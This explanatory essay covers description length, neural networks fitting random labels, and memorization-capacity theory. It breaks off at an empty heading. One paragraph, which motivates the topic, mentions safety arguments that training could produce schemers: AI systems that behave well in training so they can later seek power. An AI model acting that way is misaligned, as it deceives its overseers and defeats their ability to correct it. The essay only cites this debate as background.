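# Why neural networks easily learn functions with long descriptions: random labels, lookup tables and smooth rules

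## What makes a function long to describe, and what makes it easy to learn?

A neural network is a mathematical function that a computer adjusts until it reproduces a set of examples. Networks can learn short rules, smooth rules with thousands of coefficients, and lists of answers that follow no rule. A list without a rule takes many bits to write down, yet networks often learn one with little trouble. We therefore need to distinguish the length of a function's shortest description from the effort a network needs to learn it.

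### Networks and training

A neural network is made of neurons. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) define a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. A common activation function leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the simplest networks, the neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Once the builder has chosen the layers and the activation function, the parameters alone determine which function the network computes.

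A training set is a collection of inputs, each paired with the correct output. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) gives the usual example of images labelled "cat" or "non-cat". CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset, has 50,000 small colour training photographs, each with one of ten labels such as "frog" or "truck".

Gradient descent is the standard way of finding good parameters. It starts with random values. The computer runs the training inputs through the network, measures the average error of the outputs, and works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. In practice, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, a version called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The procedure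 never measures the length of a program. If training favours functions with short descriptions, the preference must arise indirectly, from the design of the network or the path the steps take.

### Description length

The description length of a piece of data, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints the data and halts. Changing the language changes the length by at most a constant, though that constant sometimes matters. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, so a one-line loop can print it. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and its shortest program is almost certainly a print command containing the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones and no other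 pattern. A program can use this imbalance to save a little over a quarter of the length, but not much more.

A classifier has to supply only the labels in a training set, not the images, so the relevant quantity is the description length of the labels given the images. This is the length of the shortest program that prints the labels when it is given the images as input. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) poses this as a communication problem. Alice has the images and the labels, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The roughly 150 megabytes of pixels in CIFAR-10 don't count toward the length of her message, because Bob already has them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup and describes it as common practice.

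The definition also applies to functions, except that the program must return the right output for every input it might receive, not just for a fixed list of images. A function can follow a rule and still have a long description. Suppose a rule multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by its own fixed weight and adds up the results. If the weights were chosen at random, with ten bits of precision each, then any program for the rule almost certainly needs about 10,000 bits, nearly all of them for the weights. The rule is still smooth, because a small change in one measurement makes only a small change in the result.

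No program can calculate description length in general. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives a short proof. Suppose there were such a program. One could then build it into a second program that goes through all strings in order, measures each one, and prints the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. Apart from a fixed block of code, the second program only has to contain the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. If the fixed block is much shorter than a million bits, then a short program has just printed a string that supposedly has no short program. (If the block is longer than that, a bigger number than a million does the job.)

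We can still bound the description length from above, since it is at most the length of any program that prints the data. But as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, there is no general way to prove that a given program is the shortest.

### Why almost every random labeling is long

A counting argument shows that nearly all lists are incompressible, even though we can't certify any particular one. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2^c can have a program that saves more than c bits. For savings of more than 20 bits, the fraction is below one in a million. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) states the bound for savings of c bits or more, which doubles it to 2^(1−c). As Bédard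 points out, the count overstates how many strings have short programs, because some of the programs never halt, some print a string of the wrong length, and some duplicate each other's output.

Letting the program read the images does not change this, because each program still prints only one list of labels for them, so the short programs cover no more lists than before. But we have to choose the language before the labels exist, because, as Grünwald remarks, after the coin tosses it is always possible to design a code in which the single digit 1 stands for the sequence that came up.

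There are 10^50,000 ways to assign one of ten labels to each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Specifying one label takes log2 10, or about 3.32 bits, so the whole list takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. Blier and Ollivier prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2^−c, random labels for n images in K classes need at least n log2 K − c − 1 bits, whatever the coding method, even for someone who has the images. If the CIFAR-10 labels are chosen uniformly at random, setting c = 20 shows that the chance that some program under 166,075 bits prints them is at most about one in a million.

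Now suppose the labels come from a rule instead, which adds up all the pixel values in an image and keeps the last digit of the sum. In Python this is `lambda x: sum(x) % 10`, which is 21 characters, or 168 bits. A loop that applies it to every image adds a few dozen characters. The code is the same length for 50,000 images or 50 million. Yet a person looking through the images would probably find these labels as patternless as the die rolls, and the difference in description length alone doesn't tell us which labeling a network would learn more easily.

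The real CIFAR-10 labels fall between the two. Blier and Ollivier encoded them in 45,300 bits, 27% of the plain list. In their scheme, Alice sends the first few labels directly. Alice and Bob then each train the same network on those labels, with the same code and the same random numbers, and Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the network gives a high probability takes almost no bits, and an unexpected one takes several. Both then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process until Alice has sent every label. The 45,300 bits are an upper bound on the description length and exclude the training code that the two share. Alice never sends the network's parameters. A million parameters at 32 bits each would take 32 million bits, about 200 times the plain list, so the size of a network is a poor guide to the description length of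 the labels it has learned.

Experimenters usually draw "random" labels from a pseudorandom generator, a short program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence without visible pattern. Such labels therefore have a short description, the generator plus the seed. But a network that cannot work out the seed from the labels gains nothing from this, so treating the labels as truly random does little harm.

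### Two senses of "learn" and three costs

A learner fits, or memorizes, a training set when it gives the right output on the examples in it, and generalizes when it gives the right output on inputs that were not in it. Rothschild describes accurate prediction on new images as the aim, but a learner can fit the training set without achieving this. Grünwald gives the example of a curve through data points. For any n points, a polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through all of them, but on a small sample it typically predicts further points from the same source very badly.

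*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) gives beginners the same warning about networks, that great accuracy on the training set makes a network less able to handle new data. This seems too strong as a general statement. Yang and colleagues start from the observation that networks with enough capacity to memorize their training sets generalize anyway, and they treat the reason as a fundamental question of learning theory.

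A network can fit random labels but cannot generalize from them. The die roll for a new image is independent of the earlier rolls, so any guess has a one in ten chance of being right. With the pixel-sum rule, a network can in principle generalize, but it might instead store the 50,000 answers and do no better than chance on new images. Saying that a network "learned" the rule could therefore mean that it generalizes or only that it stored the answers.

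"Easy" is ambiguous as well, because learning has at least three costs:

- parameters, or how large a network has to be to compute the function at all;
- training steps, or how long gradient descent takes to find suitable parameters;
- examples, or how large a training set the network needs before it generalizes.

Petersen and Zech divide the mathematics of deep learning along nearly the same lines, into approximation theory, optimization theory and statistical learning theory. A function can need little of one resource and a lot of another. A network of modest size can compute the pixel-sum rule if someone sets its parameters by hand, but gradient descent may never find those parameters. A network that memorizes a random list of labels for CIFAR-10 needs enough parameters to store about 166,000 bits, and no number of examples will improve its guess about an image outside the list. The later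 sections state which sense of "learn" and which resource they mean.

### Why the question comes up

The question matters partly for AI safety, where some arguments about which goals training produces assume that SGD selects for simplicity. These include arguments that training will produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so that they can later gain power for their own goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, complains that such discussions are often vague about what simplicity is. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses a fairly definite measure, the length of the code needed to write out the algorithm a network implements, which is closely related to description length. If networks readily learn functions that no short program computes, the assumption needs at least some qualification, but researchers disagree about how much. Goldblum and colleagues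 argue that neural networks do prefer data with short descriptions, while Yang and colleagues consider it an open debate whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, holds at all in networks with so many parameters.

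## What happens when an image classifier is trained on random labels?

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels for CIFAR-10. The classifiers fitted these labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings as for the real labels, even though a random list of labels takes about 166,000 bits to describe.

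### Six versions of the data

The method resembles a randomization test in statistics. The experimenters trained a network on the real data, trained the same kind of network on a copy in which chance had destroyed the relation between images and labels, and compared the two runs. They prepared the data in six ways:

- true labels: the original dataset;
- partly corrupted labels: for each image, with probability p, a randomly drawn class replaces the label;
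- random labels: a randomly drawn class replaces every label;
- shuffled pixels: one random rearrangement of the pixel positions, the same for every training and test image;
- random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image;
- Gaussian: images of pure noise, with the same mean and variance as the real ones.

Each image kept the same random label throughout training. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10. Three were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. These were AlexNet, Inception and a version of Inception without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's outputs and steadies training. The other two were fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The accuracies below are percentages, all from runs without regularization, which covers extra measures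 against overfitting.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
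| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception learned all 50,000 random labels but scored 9.78% on the test images, about the 10% expected from guessing. The experimenters had not adjusted the hyperparameters, which are settings, such as step size, that people choose before training. The networks also fitted the training labels for the images with shuffled pixels, random pixels and Gaussian noise.

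With random labels, the training error took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, saw the same delay in other networks. They call it the hunting stage and attribute it to images that pull the parameters in conflicting directions. The error started falling sooner for random-pixel and Gaussian images than for real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than, say, two photographs of frogs do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

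ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A random list of labels for it takes about 12.8 million bits, 77 times as many as for CIFAR-10. Inception V3, a larger version of the network above, got 95.20% of these labels right on the training images and 0.11% right on the test images, where guessing would get 0.1%. The experimenters hadn't tuned it for random labels, and they think some tuning would probably have brought its training accuracy to 100%.

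Most of these runs used no regularization. With weight decay, a form of regularization that pulls every weight towards zero at each step, AlexNet did not converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels. Zhang and colleagues report that Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly, though they give no figures for those runs. On ImageNet, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off a random part of a layer's output during training. So their headline, "Deep neural networks easily fit random labels", holds for most, but not all, of the set-ups they tried.

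Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels corrupted still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. Their test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels and reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing, only when every label had been corrupted. A single network could therefore learn from the remaining true labels and, usually later, memorize the wrong ones as exceptions.

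The replacement labels have to be random, not merely wrong, because a label that is never the true one still carries information about the true one. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) replaced every training label in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a random incorrect one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had learned which answer to avoid.

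### Why this broke the usual accounts of generalization

Before 2016, the standard way to explain why a trained model works on new data was to show that the model could not have fitted just anything. A typical measure is Rademacher complexity. Take the training inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function within the network's reach that matches the tosses best. The complexity is the average match over many rounds of tosses. It is close to 0 if the network can do no better than guess and 1 if it can match every toss. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the textbook guarantee for two classes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

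test error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

The random-label experiment almost directly measures this complexity, except that it uses ten classes instead of two. If a network can match any list of labels, the complexity is about 1, and the formula guarantees only that the test error is at most 100%. The VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labeling of n inputs with d coordinates each, so the problem isn't limited to the large networks in their experiments.

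Other theorists had looked at the training procedure instead. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example hardly changes the errors of the resulting model. A stable algorithm generalizes, but the definition doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish true labels from random ones. The same problem affects any bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on the architecture, the images, the number of examples and the algorithm. Without regularization, Inception's gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although all four of those things were the same. Such a bound must hold in both cases, so it can't be smaller than 90 points.

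Explicit regularization was another possible explanation for generalization, and it does help. Inception reached 89.05% on the CIFAR-10 test set with random cropping of the images and weight decay, and 85.75% without them. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization.

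The paper won a best-paper award at the ICLR conference in 2017. A 2026 post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes how it ended a period of cautious optimism among theorists, though the post admits that its title exaggerates. Theorists could still let the bound depend on the particular network that training produced, for example on the size of its weights. The follow-up post, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, recounts how Nagarajan and Kolter tested such bounds in 2019 by training small networks on larger and larger samples of MNIST. The test error went down as the samples grew, but the bounds went up.

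Not everyone agrees that the theory needed rethinking. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with a Gaussian process, a much older method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs. It too fits noisy labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well. Wilson also points to a bound that the random-label experiments leave standing. For an error between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

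test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of training examples and K is the description length of the trained function, given the network's architecture. What counts here is the one function that training arrived at, and the others that the network might have computed don't matter. A function that fits the random CIFAR-10 labels has a K of roughly 166,000 bits or more, since it could be used to print them. The square root then comes to about 1.07, so the bound promises nothing, which is correct. For a function of 10,000 bits the square root is about 0.26, and the bound guarantees a gap of no more than 26 points. This shows that a short description would be enough for generalization. It doesn't show why gradient descent should arrive at a function with a short description when the data allow one.

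Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the causes of easy optimization must differ from the causes of generalization, because optimization stayed easy even when the network could not generalize. The two may still overlap. Random labels took longer to fit, which suggests that the patterns in real labels speed up training as well as helping the network generalize.

### How much longer do random labels take?

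Zhang and colleagues say only that the training time grows by a small constant factor. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured this increase more closely. They trained convolutional networks of eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, using true labels, random labels, or "random pixels" (freshly generated noise images). They set the batch size and step size in two ways, for a total of 240 runs. Each run ended when the network had fitted all its training data or had completed 100 passes through it, called epochs.

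For networks of four times the basic width, with the batch size and step size held fixed, a simple formula describes the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on n images:

t(n) = a + b/n.

The constant a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. At n = 50,000, b/n is about 1.5 epochs, so the totals are 11.8 epochs for true labels, 36.2 for random labels and 30.9 for random pixels. Random labels took about three times as long as true ones. At the smallest size, 3,125 images, b/n is about 24 epochs, and the formula gives 34 epochs for true labels and 59 for random labels, a ratio of only 1.7.

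The formula also implies that a network needs to see each image fewer times when there are more images to memorize. Attri and Guth find this surprising for random labels, since nothing about one image helps the network predict another image's label. Multiplying both sides by n gives the total number of image viewings, an + b, which is a start-up amount of about 75,000 plus 34.7 for every image with a random label. In batches of 108 images, the start-up amount is about 700 training steps. On this reading, the result is less surprising, because a larger training set spreads the same start-up viewings over more images. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open. They treat the formula as a summary of their measurements, not as a law, and they ran each combination of settings only once.

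The effect also held only partly when the experimenters raised the batch size and the step size in proportion to the number of images. Networks still needed fewer epochs for larger sets of random labels. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared at the larger sizes, and the networks did not finish memorizing a quarter of the dataset or more within 100 epochs.

An earlier experiment points the other way. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that the number of epochs needed to fit noise rises with the size of the dataset, and rises much more steeply than for real data. Their set-up differed in several respects:

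- they replaced some or all of the images with Gaussian noise, whereas Attri and Guth's random-label runs kept the photographs;
- they counted epochs to 100% training accuracy, not 95%;
- their network was fully connected, with 4,096 units per layer, not convolutional.

How close each network was to the limit of what it could store is a more likely reason for the disagreement than the choice of inputs or the threshold, though neither paper tests this. Arpit and colleagues note that a network of fixed size must eventually run out of room as examples are added, and training plausibly slows down well before that point. The inputs probably don't explain the disagreement alone, because Attri and Guth's noise images also needed fewer epochs in larger sets when the batch size and step size were fixed. The threshold doesn't either, because the number of epochs needed to reach 100% fell too. The method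 of measurement also matters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports how long transformers, the type of network behind language models, take to memorize random labels. Memorization appeared to take two to fourteen times as long with a running score taken during the epoch with dropout on as with a score taken after each epoch with dropout off, so a twofold or threefold difference between papers doesn't mean much.

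Attri and Guth also measured how wide a network has to be to fit a training set of a given size. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between success and failure is roughly a straight line. Its slope was 0.2 to 0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels and 0.5 to 0.7 for random pixels, again with fixed batch and step sizes. At a slope of 0.4, a network has to be about 1.3 times as wide to fit twice as many images. It then has about 1.7 times as many parameters, because most of them are in layers whose size grows with the square of the width. The boundary depends on training speed as well as storage, because a network that would have succeeded in 150 epochs counts as a failure.

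### Agreement on the training images and nowhere else

Two networks that fit the same random labels could still compute very different functions. To test this, Attri and Guth trained 20 networks in each of the three conditions, varying only the random starting parameters within each condition. By the end of training, the 20 networks in every condition gave almost identical answers on the training images. On test images, the networks trained on true labels still largely agreed, while those trained on random labels increasingly disagreed as training went on, even as each grew more confident. In further runs, the answer for a given test image was equally likely to be any of the ten classes, depending on the starting parameters.

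This counts against the idea that a memorizing network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If the networks all used the same measure of similarity, they would agree on new images too. The labels seem to determine what a network does on the training images and little else, while its starting parameters determine much of what it does on new images. Attri and Guth infer that networks use no inductive bias, meaning no built-in preference among functions, when they memorize. That may be slightly too strong, because although the noise-image networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as independent guessers of equal confidence would, the random-label networks disagreed somewhat less than that.

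Gu and Tresp had reached a similar result with a different method in 2019. They used an image generator to produce pictures that one network assigned strongly to a given class, then showed them to another network. Networks trained on true labels responded alike even when they differed in size and architecture, but networks trained on random labels did not, even when they differed only in their starting parameters.

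Training on random labels also produces different weights. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the random-label experiment with a constant step size, because in the original the step size shrank towards zero while the network was still fitting the random labels. With true labels, the weight matrices of the inner layers had low rank, so they combined their inputs in only a few independent ways. With random labels, the rank was much higher. A low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to write down, so the difference is in the direction one would expect if the longer description of the random labels affects the weights, although rank is only a rough guide to description length.

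### What the networks pick up about the images

Random labels carry no information about the images, but a network trained on them still learns some of the images' structure. Arpit and colleagues had noticed that the first-layer filters of such a network look orderly. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues worked out part of the reason in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020). They trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, and then on 25,000 other images. It learned the new images faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Larger weights alone can speed up training, so they shrank the weights back to their original overall size before the second round, and the network still learned faster.

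Maennel and colleagues explain the effect through the principal components of the images, the directions in which small image patches vary most. They prove that, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, training on random labels aligns the principal components of the first layer's weights with those of the inputs. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, and gradient descent doesn't introduce one, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the inputs. They then replaced the trained filters of a small network with new random ones that had the same variances and correlations. This recovered almost the whole gain in speed, so the gain came from the statistics of the images and not from any stored label.

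Pre-training on random labels can also slow later learning, as it did with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes. Maennel and colleagues trace the slowdown to the later layers, where many neurons had become so specialized that they stopped responding once training switched to new images. The slowdown was smaller in wider networks.

The split between early and late layers also appears in the usefulness of their features, the numbers that a layer computes from an image. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random CIFAR-10 labels, then classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar features. Accuracy fell from 40.6% with an untrained network's features to 12.4%, barely better than guessing, after training on random labels. Most of the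 damage was in the deeper layers, and the early layers' features stayed nearly as useful as before training.

Data augmentation, which randomly crops, recolours, mirrors or blends each image every time it is used in training, changed the result. The network still fitted the random labels, but its features now gave 76.2% accuracy, not far below the 83.6% from training on true labels without augmentation. Only the last layers stored the random labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues argue that there were too many altered versions to memorize one by one, so the network had to find what the versions of each image have in common. Training was slow, with no visible progress for about 3,000 epochs before a sudden improvement. The useful signal comes from the augmentation, which in effect trains the network to treat two different pictures as showing the same thing. Maennel and colleagues had left augmentation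 out of their experiments for that reason.

Becker and colleagues tested whether random labels could be predicted from the features of a network trained on true labels. They trained a vision transformer, an image classifier without the usual convolutional filters, on the real ImageNet labels. At the same time, they trained a single extra layer that took the network's features and predicted one of 100,000 random labels for each image. This layer had no influence on the features, yet it got about 70% of the random labels right. Part of that must be due to the layer's size, since it needs a separate set of weights for each of the 100,000 labels. But the same layer failed on the features of an untrained network, and got almost nothing right when attached after the first block of the trained one. The features the network learned for recognizing real classes therefore also distinguished individual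 photographs well enough for a single layer to predict most of their random labels.

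## How large must a network be to store a lookup table?

The networks that fitted 50,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 had 1.2 to 1.7 million parameters, far more than the task requires. If parameters have ordinary precision, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of random bits in the table. Theorists have designed networks with far fewer parameters than labels, but those parameters have extremely many digits. Trained language models store between about half a bit and four bits per parameter, depending on how long they train and what the experimenters count as stored.

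### One threshold for each point

The two-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, which can fit any labels for n different inputs with 2n + d weights, comes with a recipe for those weights. Each input has d coordinates, and the hidden neurons use ReLU, the activation function that turns negative totals into zero. The recipe has three steps:

1. Project the inputs onto a line. Choose d numbers, multiply each coordinate of an input by its number, and add up the products. The sum is the input's position on the line. Two different inputs land on the same position only if the chosen direction is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, so a random direction almost certainly keeps all n positions apart.
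2. Put one threshold before each position, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Hidden neuron j computes max(x − bⱼ, 0), which is zero up to its threshold and then rises in a straight line.
3. Find the output weights w₁, …, wₙ one at a time. The network's output is w₁ max(x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(x − bₙ, 0). The point x₁ lies beyond the threshold b₁ only, so its label fixes w₁. The point x₂ lies beyond b₁ and b₂, and w₁ is already known, so its label fixes w₂, and so on.

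Mathematicians call such a system of equations triangular. It always has a solution here, because every point lies strictly beyond its own threshold.

Take four inputs with positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, thresholds 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. The equations are:

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2;
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6;
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0, so w₃ = 8;
- 3.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 1.5w₃ + 0.5w₄ = 1, so w₄ = −6.

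Any other four labels would have worked. Between the points, the output follows the straight lines, so it is 2 at position 1.5, −2 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.5, although every label is 0 or 1.

The theorem requires only that the inputs differ, but the distances between them affect the weights. If two neighbouring positions are 0.001 apart and have the labels 0 and 1, the output has to rise by 1 over that distance, which takes a slope of at least 1,000.

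The count of 2n + d consists of d numbers for the projection, n thresholds and n output weights. For CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 coordinates, the total is 103,072. This is a little misleading because all 50,000 hidden neurons share one projection, whereas each hidden neuron in an ordinary network has its own 3,072 weights. *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) therefore counts (d + 2)n connections for the same construction, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. That is about 93 times the size of the small Inception network that learned the random labels in practice.

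### Fewer neurons, then fewer parameters

Adding a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of neurons needed. Yun and his co-authors show that two hidden layers of about 2√n neurons each can store the labels of any n distinct inputs, instead of using one hidden neuron per label. They choose the weights so that each input switches on its own combination of neurons, which allows every neuron to be used for many inputs. For CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 448 neurons each would be enough, giving a network with about 1.58 million weights and biases, close to Inception's 1.65 million. Yun and his co-authors also show that three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons can fit a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, once any photographs with inconsistent labels are left out.

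These networks have few neurons but still more than n parameters, since two layers of 2√n neurons have 4n connections between them. Sontag had proved in 1997 that a network with the usual activation functions and far fewer than n parameters always fails to represent some labeling of some set of n inputs. The later constructions avoid this limit by assuming that no two inputs lie too close together.

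Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, assume that the largest distance between two inputs is less than Δ times the smallest. About n^(2/3) parameters are then enough to store n labels, plus an amount that grows only with the logarithm of Δ. Digital images meet this assumption because their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Two different CIFAR-10 images are at least 1 apart and at most about 14,100 apart, so log₂ Δ is under 14. For a million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters suffice. The layers can be as narrow as three neurons, but the number of layers has to grow with n.

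Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters to about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that every input lies within a distance r of the origin and that no two inputs are closer than δ. Their network, too, begins by projecting the inputs onto a line. It then stretches the line until neighbouring positions are at least 2 apart, so that they still differ after rounding down to whole numbers. The designer divides the positions into roughly √n groups of roughly √n neighbours and stores two long whole numbers for each group. One joins the positions of the group's members in binary, and the other joins their labels.

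Suppose a group has four members, at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12, with the labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. In four-digit binary, the positions are 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1100. Joined together, they make 0011011010011100, which is the number 13,980. The labels make 1001, which is 9. For an input at position 9, the network retrieves this group's two numbers, 13,980 and 9. It reads 13,980 in blocks of four binary digits, finds position 9 in the third block, and returns the third binary digit of the label number, which is 0. The network extracts the digits one after another, so it has about √n layers but is only 12 neurons wide.

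No ReLU network can do much better. An older theorem shows that a ReLU network with P parameters can represent every labeling of at most about P² inputs, even for the most favourable inputs. Storing arbitrary labels for n inputs therefore takes at least about √n parameters. Vardi and colleagues note the surprising consequence that storing labels for any well-separated set of n inputs takes hardly more parameters than storing them for a single favourable set.

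The constructions of Yun and Vardi are two extremes of a trade-off between width and depth. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, place the inputs in a ball of radius 1, at least δ apart. If 1/δ grows like a power of n, width times depth has to be about √n, and the balance between them can vary within wide limits. A network has roughly width² × depth parameters, so deep, narrow networks use the fewest. For a million labels, width times depth must be about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A network with a width of 1,000 and a few layers has millions of parameters, while one with a width of 10 and a depth of 100 has about 10,000. If δ is exponentially small in n, however, Yang and Yang show that width² × depth must be at least about n, so even deep, narrow networks need at least about n parameters.

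| Construction | Shape | Parameters for n labels | Assumption about the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | one hidden layer of n neurons | 2n + d, with a shared projection | all different |
| Yun and colleagues | two hidden layers of about 2√n neurons | about 4n + 2d√n | all different |
| Park and colleagues | narrow, with depth growing with n | about n^(2/3) | largest distance less than Δ times the smallest |
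| Vardi and colleagues | width 12, depth about √n | about √n + d | within radius r, at least δ apart |
| Yang and Yang | width × depth about √n | about width² × depth | within radius 1, at least δ apart |

All five constructions have to work for any labels, but Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, start from one particular dataset with two classes. They cover each class with balls that stay clear of the other class, using large balls far from the boundary and small ones near it. The size of their network depends on the number of balls and the geometry of the two classes, so adding inputs inside the existing balls doesn't require a larger network. Random labels remove most of this advantage. An input's neighbours are then about equally likely to have either label, so a typical ball can hold very few inputs, and in the worst case the number of neurons grows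 slightly faster than the number of inputs.

Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, extend this method to convolutional networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts sideways, up or down. They measure the distance between two images after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible, and they require the centres of opposing balls to be at least δ apart by this measure. Such a network can't store a lookup table that gives an image and a shifted copy of it different labels.

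Most of these theorems require the network to output the correct label only at the inputs themselves. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that requiring the same label throughout a small ball around each input takes more parameters as the balls grow.

### Why the small networks need long weights

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16 or 32. P parameters of b bits each have 2^(Pb) possible settings, so a network with a given architecture can compute at most 2^(Pb) different functions. There are 2^n ways to label n inputs with zeros and ones. A network that can represent all of them therefore needs

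Pb ≥ n.

This is the earlier counting argument about short programs, applied to parameter settings instead. Vardi and colleagues also let the designer choose which neurons to connect, which adds about log P bits per parameter and changes the result little.

With K classes instead of two, the right-hand side becomes n log₂ K. For CIFAR-10 that is about 166,000 bits, so a network with 32-bit parameters needs at least 5,191 of them. The small Inception network has 318 times as many.

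To store a million arbitrary labels of zero or one, a network with 32-bit parameters needs at least 31,250 parameters. A network with only 1,000 parameters, the square root of a million, would need at least 1,000 bits in each. Vardi's construction has weights of about √n bits for n labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it reduces the number of parameters but not the total number of bits. Vardi and colleagues also prove that, for any ε from 0 to ½, n^(1−ε) parameters are enough if each has about n^ε bits, and that shorter weights are not enough. They point out that weights this long are difficult to handle on real computers, and they leave open whether gradient descent could find such a network.

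The bound applies to Park's ImageNet example too. A million labels from 1,000 classes contain about 10 million bits, so each of the 0.7 million parameters would have to store more than 14 bits, leaving less than 2 bits to spare in a 16-bit parameter.

Description length leads to the same limit, because a network that has stored the labels, together with the code that runs it, is a program for printing them. The network's size in bits must therefore be at least the length of the table's shortest description, minus a constant for that code. This limit doesn't determine how many training steps the network needs. The next section discusses whether gradient descent finds any of these fits.

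### How many bits do trained language models store?

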